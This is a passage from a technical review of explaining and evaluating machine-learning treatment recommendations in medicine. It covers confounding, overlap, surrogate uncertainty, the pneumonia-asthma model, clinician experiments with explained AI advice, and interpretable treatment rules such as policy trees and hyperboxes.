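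It also helps to describe the excluded patients in words, so that a doctor can recognize them. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) uses decision trees to find groups without overlap. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) uses short rules made of simple conditions to describe the patients who do have overlap, and these rules often performed about as well as black-box methods. The tree model in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification* gives no effect estimate for groups without overlap. Withholding the estimate is a sensible default, since doctors who never give a drug to a certain kind of patient may have a good reason.

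### Unlimited synthetic patients, limited real ones

Suppose a trial gives the drug to 100 patients, of whom 70 recover, and withholds it from 100 others, of whom 60 recover. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 6.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23. A model trained on this trial can't estimate the average effect any more precisely than that.

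Suppose we fit a surrogate to the model's predictions for m synthetic patients, half of them treated. If the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the usual formula gives the drug's coefficient a standard error of about 2 × 5/√m points.

| Synthetic patients | Standard error of the surrogate's coefficient | Standard error from the real patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 6.7 |
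| 100,000 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.003 | 6.7 |

The surrogate's standard error measures only how precisely the analyst has computed the best line through the model's predictions. It would be far too small if reported as the uncertainty about the drug. Adding more synthetic patients doesn't remove bias, as the LI-ITR simulation showed when LIME's errors stayed the same with more of them.

A more realistic interval has to include the uncertainty from the real data. One way is to draw a new sample of patients from the records with replacement, retrain the black-box model, refit the surrogate, and repeat this many times. The spread of a coefficient across the repeats shows how much it depends on which patients were in the data. But if the model smooths away part of a real effect, it may do so in every repeat, and the interval will then be centred on the wrong value.

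The method that Morzywołek and colleagues use to test variable importance deals with this second problem by going back to the patients' real outcomes. For each patient, it starts from the model's contrast and adds a correction:

- for a treated patient, (y − f(x, 1)) / p
- for an untreated patient, −(y − f(x, 0)) / (1 − p)

Here y is the patient's real outcome and p is the probability that a patient with these characteristics gets the drug. The model that ignored severity gave everyone a contrast of −14. If p accounts for severity, it is 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones, and the corrections average +24 over the 200 patients. This brings the estimate to +10, the true effect. A good model of who gets treated can make up for a bad outcome model, and vice versa. If severity isn't recorded, both models are wrong and the correction fails.

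This method gives valid intervals only under several conditions. Every patient's probability of each treatment must stay above some fixed minimum. The analyst must train the models on different patients from those used for the estimate, or rotate the patients through both roles. The product of the outcome and treatment models' errors must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of patients n grows.

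Morzywołek and colleagues obtain confidence bands for a smoothed measure of each variable's importance, not for a surrogate's coefficients. An analyst who wants intervals for a local rule could instead take real patients similar to the one in question and regress their corrected contrasts on a few tailoring variables. The standard errors would then depend on the number of real patients and would often be large. For an unusual patient, they might be too large to support any recommendation.

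### Estimating what a rule achieves

A rule's value is a more direct test of its advice than any explanation. When severity is recorded, the weighted formula from the start of this report correctly estimates that 70% of patients in the example would recover if everyone took the drug and 60% if nobody did. Without severity, every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of treatment, and the estimates become 58% and 72%. The estimated value then favours treating nobody, the same wrong rule that the model favours. Testing on new patients guards against overfitting but not against confounding.

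Averaging the model's own predictions under the treatments it recommends is an even weaker check, because the model is then marking its own work.

Poor overlap makes the weighted estimate unreliable as well. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability* warns that a few patients with very large weights can make it unstable and biased. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. In the example, the 80 severe patients on the drug each have a weight of 1.25 and the 20 mild ones each have a weight of 5, so these 100 patients provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. If only 2 of the 100 mild patients had taken the drug, each would have a weight of 50, and the 82 treated patients would provide about as much information as 8 equally weighted ones.

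Dropping patients with poor overlap helps only partly. In one of the restricted groups in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, the effective sample size at three years was still only about 25% to 35% of the original number. Part of that loss occurs because the analysis drops people who depart from the treatment under study during follow-up. The estimate from a restricted group also applies only to that group, so *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* recommends publishing a description of the group with the estimate.

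In a large randomized trial, each arm would have about the same share of severe cases, so the recovery rates would be near 70% and 60% even if nobody recorded severity. An analyst can apply the same formula to a trial that compared two drugs, using the treatment probabilities from the trial's design.

A new trial could instead randomly assign patients to follow the rule or to receive standard care. This is inefficient when the two usually agree. LI-ITR's rule differs from giving everyone tamoxifen for only 28 of 454 women. If following the rule improved those women's chances by 10 percentage points, the average difference between the trial's arms would be about 0.6 points. Randomizing only the patients for whom the rule and standard care disagree would need far fewer people.

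### Why a plausible explanation is weak evidence

Checking whether a model's explanation makes medical sense is quicker than running a trial, but how much a plausible explanation should reassure a doctor depends on how often wrong models also produce one. Suppose doctors would find the explanation plausible for 90% of models that give the right advice and 70% of those that give the wrong advice. If half of all models are right, a plausible explanation raises the probability that this one is right only from 50% to 56%. An implausible explanation is more informative, since it raises the probability that the model is wrong from 50% to 75%.

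These percentages are invented, but wrong models probably often produce plausible explanations. The −14 in the confounding example would look reasonable for any drug with known side effects. If the confounding had run the other way, a large positive effect would have looked just as reasonable. So reading explanations is mainly useful for finding faults, and only if a doctor notices them (the next section covers how often that happens).

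### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the history of the pneumonia model mentioned earlier. A project in the mid-1990s aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

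The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was a real pattern in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But the rule was dangerous in a model meant to help decide who could stay at home.

The model had learned to predict each patient's outcome under the care that such patients usually got, but the decision depended on how the patient would do at home. Recording the care might not have fixed this. If nearly all asthmatic patients went to intensive care, the data contained few who stayed at home, so a model would have had to extrapolate.

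The researchers found the fault in a different, readable model and concluded that the neural network must have learned it too. Nobody found it by explaining the network, though people often cite this case as an argument for explaining black-box models. The researchers knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For instance, it might have learned that pregnant women were at low risk because they also got more aggressive care. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing a single coefficient.

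About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up one curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables, and it was slightly more accurate than a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons, and the original project had missed both of these patterns. The heart rate curve exposed a different problem: the data recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because someone had coded every normal or missing value that way.

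Doctors could spot the problem with the asthma rule by inspection because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They would be much less likely to spot a confounder that pushed a coefficient in the direction they expected, or one that distorted the coefficient for a new drug they had no strong expectations about.

Finding the fault also didn't reveal the correct risk for asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) deletes it, which gives these patients an average risk, and acknowledges that their true risk may be higher. Both repairs rest on medical judgement, because the data can't show how asthmatic patients would do without the extra care. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out that the original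 is a good model for a health insurer that wants to predict deaths under the care patients get.

Even the standard account of why the model went wrong is plausible but not fully verified. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied people with severe sepsis in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain that gap, since every patient in the study was admitted. The comparison doesn't adjust for age or severity, and it concerns sepsis, so it doesn't refute the account for pneumonia. But faster admission may not be the whole reason that asthmatic patients did better, and an analyst would need data on the care each patient received to find out.

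## Do explanations improve clinicians' treatment decisions?

Explanations improve clinicians' decisions in some experiments, but they make no difference at least as often, and they can make wrong advice more persuasive. Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of health professionals working with AI advice (*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, 2026). Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance, such as the share of correct diagnoses. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two.

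In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging because clinicians accepted it more often. Two of these are also among the five studies in which explanations improved performance overall. Both results are possible because the overall effect depends on how often the advice is wrong.

Suppose an explanation makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the system's advice when it differs from their own first choice, and that either the doctor or the system is right each time. If the system is right in 70 of 100 such disagreements, the explanation turns 7 wrong decisions into right ones and 3 right decisions into wrong ones, a net gain of 4. If the system is right in only 40, there is a net loss of 2. So the result of an experiment depends partly on how much wrong advice the researchers include.

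An explanation should make doctors accept right advice more readily than wrong advice; otherwise it only persuades them. Jackson and colleagues call this goal "appropriate trust". Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Only 13 of the 45 studies reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

The review contains little about treatment, since 36 of the studies concerned diagnosis and only three concerned prescribing. Most of the studies used images or video, and only two took place in real clinics. Results on diagnosis may not apply to treatment, because a scan or biopsy can often settle a diagnosis but cannot show which of two drugs would have worked better.

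### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with advice that supposedly came from machine learning. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made a third of it wrong. Five specialists rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. A clinician's score for each choice was the specialists' most common rating of that drug.

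The advice came with one of three explanations or with none. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the advice. The heuristic explanation gave prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia. Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357.

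| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.262 when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, significantly lower than the 0.357 they scored without advice. That difference combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the wrong advice. Wrong advice alone lowered the score to 0.298, so the explanation can account for only the remaining 0.036. Judging by the published confidence intervals, that is about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can worsen overreliance. Their data are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. The data do give good reason to doubt that listing the important features protects clinicians from bad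 advice.

The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Following every recommendation would have given a score of 0.667, but they averaged 0.356 with advice, about the same as without it. Right advice raised the score from 0.357 to 0.384, about 4% of the possible improvement, and the difference wasn't significant. Wrong advice lowered it to 0.299, about 16% of the possible loss. The clinicians could have scored much higher by recognizing good advice, but none of the three types of explanation measurably helped them do so.

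The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, which made it hard for clinicians to work out how far to trust the advice. A hospital doctor would use one system for months and might learn where it goes wrong. The scores also measure agreement with five specialists from the northeastern United States rather than patients' outcomes.

### Setting doses in intensive care

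Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often requires intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors disagree widely about the doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of both for patients from an American hospital database. Some doctors saw only the patient's data. Others also saw what earlier doctors had given similar patients, or the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, a real system, with or without an explanation.

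The system's advice clearly influenced doctors' doses, but adding an explanation didn't increase that influence. Compared with doctors who saw only the data, those who saw the advice chose fluid doses that differed by 90 ml an hour on average, and those who also saw an explanation chose doses that differed by 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Seeing earlier doctors' doses had a smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant.

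These figures can't show whether the advice improved the doctors' decisions, since nobody knows the best dose for each patient. The explanation the doctors saw also left out most of what a doctor would want to know. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their group. This helps explain why the patient was placed in that group, but not why a patient in that group should get more fluid instead of less. An explanation of the treatment contrast might have had more effect.

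The doctors probably didn't study the explanation for long. They took 83 seconds per case when they saw the explanation and 79 seconds with the advice alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, more realistic experiment by some of the same researchers. Thirty-eight doctors worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, chose doses, read the advice of a supposed AI system and could then change the doses. The advice was deliberately unsafe for two of the six patients. For example, it recommended a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure.

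The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop each recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a second opinion, which would probably have alerted them to the danger. Doctors asked for a second opinion more often after unsafe advice (57%) than before any advice (40%). In one of the two cases, the nurse then argued for the unsafe advice, and two junior doctors who had rejected it changed their minds.

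Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation on the screen, so the experiment can't measure what they contributed. But usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that the explanations contributed little. After unsafe advice, the doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often than after safe advice, but they didn't look more at the explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may have rejected the unsafe doses simply because the doses were so extreme. Noticing extreme doses wouldn't help with a treatment rule that picks the slightly worse of two standard drugs, since both recommendations would look normal.

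### Adjusting insulin

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable of the treatment experiments, which is also the smallest. Eight clinicians used the records of 40 hospital patients to set insulin doses in three rounds, at least a week apart. They had no help in the first round, saw the model's recommended dose in the second, and saw the dose with an explanation in the third. The errors in the table are average differences from the doses chosen by a panel of three specialists.

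| Round | Error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the first round to the third was statistically significant, but the changes between consecutive rounds were not, so the explanation's share of the improvement, 0.12 units, is uncertain. Every clinician also saw the explanations last, so some of the gain may come from practice with the task and the patients. The clinicians with one to three years of experience improved significantly, while the more experienced ones hardly changed.

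The explanations in this study were adjusted to fit medical knowledge, so they don't purely describe the model. A method related to SHAP first calculated the contributions of single variables and pairs of variables. A panel of specialists then marked the ones that conflicted with medical knowledge, and the researchers added penalties to the calculation to discourage such contributions. In one example, a patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation gave this combination a negative effect on the next dose, although a rise in blood sugar after a cut in insulin is a reason to give more. The corrected explanation gave it a positive effect.

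The correction changed the explanation but not the model that recommends the dose. If the original explanation was a calculation error, the new one is better. If the model had learned to reduce the dose in this situation, the new explanation hides a fault that a doctor needs to see. The same procedure would have removed the negative asthma term from the pneumonia model's explanation but left its effect on the predictions. The specialists agreed much more with the corrected explanations, but their agreement doesn't show whether the fault was in the original explanation or in the model.

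The researchers also tested ten cases with shuffled explanations that no longer made medical sense. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for less experienced clinicians. This suggests that the content of an explanation matters, but the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may only reflect lower confidence.

### The larger experiments on diagnosis

Experiments on diagnosis have included more clinicians and make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. The best-known, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians had to decide whether patients with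 acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions. Explanations didn't reduce that harm. At those rates, the losses would cancel the gains if a little over a quarter of the predictions came from the biased model.

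Even when the model is good, most of the benefit may come from the prediction rather than the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and highlighting of the areas that influenced it. The gain from adding the highlighting wasn't statistically significant.

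### What clinicians like and what they do

Clinicians often say they want explanations, and they have clear preferences among them. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten hospital doctors real COVID-19 cases, with predictions of whether each patient needed admission or could go home. Each case came with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a rule from a local decision tree (much like LORE's), and an explanation from a Bayesian network, a readable model of how the variables depend on one another.

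Doctors preferred SHAP overall, but this varied by speciality. Infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their assessments. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors carry in their heads. SHAP was also the quickest to read. Two doctors who talked through their reasoning spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree.

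The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. This looks like severe overreliance, but the high agreement could have other causes. A prediction counted as wrong if the hospital had made the opposite decision, and many of these cases were probably borderline. Each doctor also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have built up trust. No group worked without explanations, so there is no way to tell from this study whether the explanations increased agreement.

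Clinicians' ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the explained advice. In the antidepressant experiment, the type of explanation did not significantly affect how helpful clinicians found the advice or how confident they felt. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning tended to rate the advice as more helpful, but they chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

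Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy, as it did among the more experienced clinicians in the insulin study. This is a risk because a doctor who feels more confident has less reason to check the chart again or call a colleague. A hospital that chooses the explanation its doctors like best may therefore get one that reassures them without improving their prescribing.

Clinicians' preferences are still useful for designing a display that people will read. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, professionals who treat heart disease favoured SHAP over anchors and counterfactual explanations, but none of the three met all their needs. They wanted a quick SHAP chart first, with anchors as short cues and counterfactuals for difficult cases. The study also warns against inferring treatment steps from a counterfactual.

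### Why explanations may not catch wrong advice

An explanation might persuade people just by being present, whatever it contains. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, outside medicine, in which people moved further toward a system's advice when it came with an explanation, even a poor one, and the quality of the explanation made no difference to how far they moved. The evidence for this effect in clinicians is weaker. If it held for them, the placebo explanation in the antidepressant experiment should have raised scores when the advice was right and lowered them when it was wrong. Instead, scores were slightly lower with right advice (0.357 against 0.394) and slightly higher with wrong advice (0.311 against 0.298), and neither difference was significant. In the insulin study, shuffled explanations also had a different effect from proper ones, which shouldn't happen if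 only presence matters.

There is better evidence that clinicians judge explanations by plausibility. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior doctor who treats newborns preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Several doctors in the experiment on sepsis doses said the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible. The insulin results fit this too, since the shuffled explanations were designed to be implausible.

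But wrong advice can come with plausible reasons too. The feature-based explanations in the antidepressant experiment listed real facts from the patient's history, so a doctor who checked them would have found nothing false, even when the recommended drug was the worst choice. Conversely, if a model has found a real pattern that doctors don't know about, its explanation will look odd, and they may reject advice that would have helped.

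Doctors may also fail to catch errors because most explanations give them little to check. A doctor can confirm that a patient's creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL, but no test on that patient will confirm that this level lowers a drug's benefit by 4 points. The heuristic explanations came closest to being checkable because they stated general prescribing rules, including reasons to avoid a drug. A doctor about to accept venlafaxine for a patient with high blood pressure and heart disease can recognize the conflict from such a rule without knowing how the model works. When the advice was wrong, clinicians who saw these explanations had the highest average score, 0.327, but the differences between explanation types weren't significant.

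The eye-tracking results from the simulated ward suggest that doctors may not check an explanation even when it gives them something to check. This account has the least direct support, because no experiment described here varied only how easily doctors could check an explanation. None of the treatment experiments included a data error like the bilirubin value in the wrong units, although catching such errors is one of the most realistic uses of a local explanation.

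### When explanations helped

Explanations have the best chance of helping when the advice is nearly always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but all the advice in that study was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians more willing to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy. The result is useful for a hospital that already knows its system is very accurate, but it doesn't show that explanations help doctors tell right advice from wrong.

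Some studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues do provide such evidence. In two of them, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, presumably because the reasons looked bad. In two others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. However, one of those two is also among the three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more damaging.

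Explanations of the individual case also did better than general descriptions of the model, with better performance in one study and more agreement with the advice in another. This supports the basic idea of local explanations. But two studies that compared different kinds found no difference in performance, so the choice between them may matter less than developers hope.

Experience has a less consistent effect. In the insulin study, junior clinicians gained the most, which makes sense because they had more to learn. Jackson and colleagues found that experts were generally less willing to follow AI advice, which makes them miss some good recommendations but protects them from bad ones. Yet in one study, when the system reported low certainty, explanations helped only the experts. Doctors may need to know the disease well already to use an explanation when the system is uncertain.

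Doctors also have to take the advice seriously before an explanation can affect patients at all. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in real hospitals, a randomized trial on preventing blood clots in children and a study of emergency triage. In both, clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change. These studies concern AI advice in general, so they can't show whether better explanations would have changed the doctors' minds, or whether that would have been good for the patients. (Whether hospitals should put the effort into testing models instead is a question for the next section.)

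### Rules from a mixture of experts

None of the experiments described here gave doctors a patient-specific treatment rule from a mixture of experts, and Jackson and colleagues mention no such experiment in their review. In the closest test, the sales experiment by Ismail and colleagues, participants only had to predict the model's output, not decide whether to follow it.

A rule from LI-ITR might work better than the explanations in these experiments. It describes the difference between two treatments, which the sepsis explanation didn't, and its switching point could show the doctor that a small change in the patient's data would reverse the recommendation. But the rule could mislead in the same way as the feature-based explanations, by combining a few true facts about the patient with a treatment contrast that nobody can check. It also wouldn't explain why the gate selected that rule.

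Researchers could test whether explanations improve treatment decisions by randomly assigning doctors to see a model's recommendation either alone or with the local rule. Each doctor should choose a treatment before seeing either, so that researchers can tell who changed their mind. Some of the recommendations should be wrong because of data errors that the rule would expose, and others because of confounding in the model's training records. If the rule is useful as a check, doctors who see it should catch more of the data errors, but probably not more of the confounding errors, which a faithful rule reproduces.

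## Should a flexible model be explained, replaced by a simple one, or only tested?

Explanations help clinicians only some of the time. A hospital with an accurate but opaque treatment model could instead replace it with a rule simple enough to read, or test the model thoroughly and use it without explanations.

### Why keep the flexible model?

People who want to keep the flexible model and explain it assume that treatment response is too irregular for one readable rule to capture. If they are right, replacing the model with a simple one would give some patients the wrong drug. Explaining the model with local rules avoids those errors because the flexible model still makes the recommendations.

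Replacing a flexible model with a simple one can make treatment choices much less accurate. In the simulation by Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues, a single linear rule chose the better treatment for 83% of patients and the black-box model for 99%. But that simulation had four regions with different treatment effects. In the breast cancer records, no individualized rule clearly beat giving every woman tamoxifen, so there was little benefit to lose by using a simple rule.

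The best rule can also be simple when the treatment contrast isn't, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective*, point out. Suppose the contrast is (x − 0.5)(x + 3), with x between −1 and 1. This is a curve, but x + 3 is always positive, so the rule "treat if x is above 0.5" is right for everyone. In general, the value that a rule d gives up compared with the best possible rule is

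E[ |τ(X)| · 1{d(X) is the worse treatment} ],

where τ is the true difference between the treatments. If a rule is wrong for 10% of patients, and the better treatment would have gained them 2 points on average, the loss is 0.2 points per patient. Many of a simple rule's mistakes fall near the switching point, where little depends on the choice. A simple rule can therefore predict the contrast much less accurately than a flexible model and still achieve nearly the same value.

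### Rudin's dilemma

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that an explanation of a black box is wrong wherever it disagrees with the model, and that a hospital could replace the model with any explanation that always agrees with it. She also argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the variables are meaningful, as clinical measurements are.

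The dilemma is strongest against an explanation meant to cover all patients. A local surrogate is meant to match the model only near one patient. Even a perfect local surrogate can't replace the model, because the next patient needs a new surrogate and the analyst needs the model to fit it. But if a handful of local rules covers everybody, the objection returns, because a hospital could use those rules as its model, as in Ismail and colleagues' mixture of experts. This removes the black box only if people can read the gate, which assigns patients to rules.

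An analyst can also catch some of a local surrogate's errors by running it and the model on the patient's record and comparing their recommendations. If they agree for 95% of patients, the hospital can withhold the explanation for the other 5%, though many of those will be borderline patients whose doctors wanted one. But a surrogate can match the model's recommendation and still give the wrong reasons, since two lines can match the model at the patient's value and have very different slopes, as in the creatinine example. Rudin's objection therefore still applies to the coefficients and switching points, which are the parts a doctor reads.

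*B-SLIM* makes the related statistical objection that fitting a second model to the predicted contrasts takes extra work and adds estimation error. An analyst could avoid both by making the contrast readable from the start.

### Trees, lists and boxes

A policy tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a treatment. Suppose a drug adds 5 points to a health score for patients under 65 with low inflammation and for older patients with high inflammation, and takes 5 points off for everyone else. The four groups are the same size. A tree of depth two, meaning two questions per patient, gives the right advice to all of them:

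- Under 65: treat if inflammation is low.
- 65 or over: treat if inflammation is high.

Treating everyone gains nothing on average, while following the tree gains 2.5 points per patient. Many tree-building programs would miss this rule because they choose one split at a time, and splitting by age or inflammation alone leaves an average effect of zero in both groups.

An exhaustive search finds it. Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, describe how. The analyst first estimates each patient's outcome under every treatment. For each possible first split, the program then finds the best tree for the patients on either side and adds the two totals. The best total for a group N at depth d is

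R(d, N) = max over splits of [ R(d − 1, N_left) + R(d − 1, N_right) ],

and at depth 0 the whole group gets whichever single treatment has the highest total. Earlier programs coped only with shallow trees and small datasets. Cussens and colleagues made the search nearly 50 times faster, partly by skipping splits that can't win. Moving a patient from one side of a split to the other can raise the total by at most the gap between her best and worst estimated outcomes, so the program can often reject a split without searching below it.

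A decision list is a series of if-then rules that a doctor reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. In a rule set the order doesn't matter, and a patient gets the treatment if she meets every condition of at least one rule. For example, a doctor might treat patients who have

- no kidney disease, a raised marker and fever, or
- no kidney disease, a raised marker and low blood pressure.

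Chiu shows that two overlapping rules like these need a tree of depth four, because each split can test only one variable. That tree would still be readable, since it has only five end points. But a search that allows trees this deep also allows trees with 16 end points, whereas an analyst can restrict a search over rule sets to a few short rules. Chiu's algorithm takes its treatment effects from another model, often a flexible one, so its more readable rules can repeat that model's errors.

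Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, write treatment rules as ranges of patient characteristics, such as "age 20 to 60 and weight 50 to 80 kg". Each rule defines a box, and everyone inside at least one box gets the treatment. With enough boxes, the method can approximate practically any treatment rule, but the full list would then be too long to read. A doctor could still use the box that contains her patient as an exact local explanation. A patient outside every box has no such short explanation, because the recommendation depends on her being outside all of them.

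Tschernutter and colleagues tested hyperbox rules on simulated patients for whom the better treatment depended on whether the product of four variables was positive. The rules lost less value than decision lists, trees and linear rules, and with more boxes they did about as well as a neural network. The problem suits hyperboxes, since eight of them describe the best rule exactly and the researchers allowed up to ten. The researchers then fitted rules to a trial with 1,056 HIV patients, comparing one drug with a combination of two. Nine of ten practitioners rated the rules as more readable than not, and nine said they would consider using them. These ratings don't show whether the rules would help patients.

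### Short formulas

A linear rule recommends the treatment when a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics is positive. To keep the sum short, Zhang and colleagues use the adaptive lasso, which adds the penalty

λ · Σ |ηⱼ| / |η̂ⱼ|,

where ηⱼ is the weight on variable j and η̂ⱼ is a first estimate of it made without a penalty. A variable with a first estimate of 2 pays a quarter of the rate of a variable with a first estimate of 0.5. Weak variables tend to drop out, while strong ones shrink less than they would under the ordinary lasso.

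In a simulation with 3,000 training patients and 20 variables, only two of which mattered, these linear rules did better than causal forest. The abstract also reports an advantage over R-learning, a method that estimates the contrast directly, but the results section describes their performance as comparable.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to 2,190 migraine patients, 884 of whom had started a newer drug, galcanezumab, while the others had started standard preventive treatments. A rule with 15 variables had an estimated value of 3.03 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 4.54), compared with 0.47 for giving everyone galcanezumab. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the researchers estimated the rule's value on the same patients they had used to choose it. The values must also be on another scale or contain an error, because the stated outcome is the share of patients who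 respond to treatment, which can't exceed 1.

The rule is, however, easy to inspect. Its fifth most important variable is whether the patient is Black, although the researchers say they removed ethnicity from the rule for ethical reasons. A reader can see this at once in a list of 15 variables but could easily miss it in a neural network.

A straight-line term can't represent a U shape like the one reported for CYP2D6. Maronge, Huling and Chen (2023), in *A Reluctant Additive Model Framework for Interpretable Nonlinear Individualized Treatment Rules*, let a variable have its own curve only when the data support one. Their method fits straight lines first, looks for curves in what the lines leave unexplained, and then penalizes curved terms at least as heavily as straight ones. A doctor can read each curve from a chart. The formula has no interactions between variables, so it would miss the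 pattern of age and inflammation that the depth-two tree captures.

### A readable contrast with an opaque prognosis

B-SLIM models the prognostic part with a flexible sum of trees, since that part cancels out of the treatment choice. Its treatment contrast is a linear formula that includes products of pairs of variables. A prior shrinks most coefficients toward zero, and the method gives a 95% credible interval for each coefficient and for each patient's contrast. The formula can still be long, because twenty numerical variables produce 190 products and shrinking their coefficients doesn't remove them from the formula.

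The researchers compared B-SLIM with Bayesian causal forest, which uses trees for both parts. The table gives the typical error in a patient's estimated contrast, averaged over 200 simulated datasets in which prognosis was nonlinear.

| True treatment effect | Patients | B-SLIM | Bayesian causal forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on a product of two variables | 500 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Depends on a product of two variables | 3,000 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
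| Gentle S-shaped curve | 500 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Gentle S-shaped curve | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Steep S-shaped curve | 500 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Steep S-shaped curve | 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

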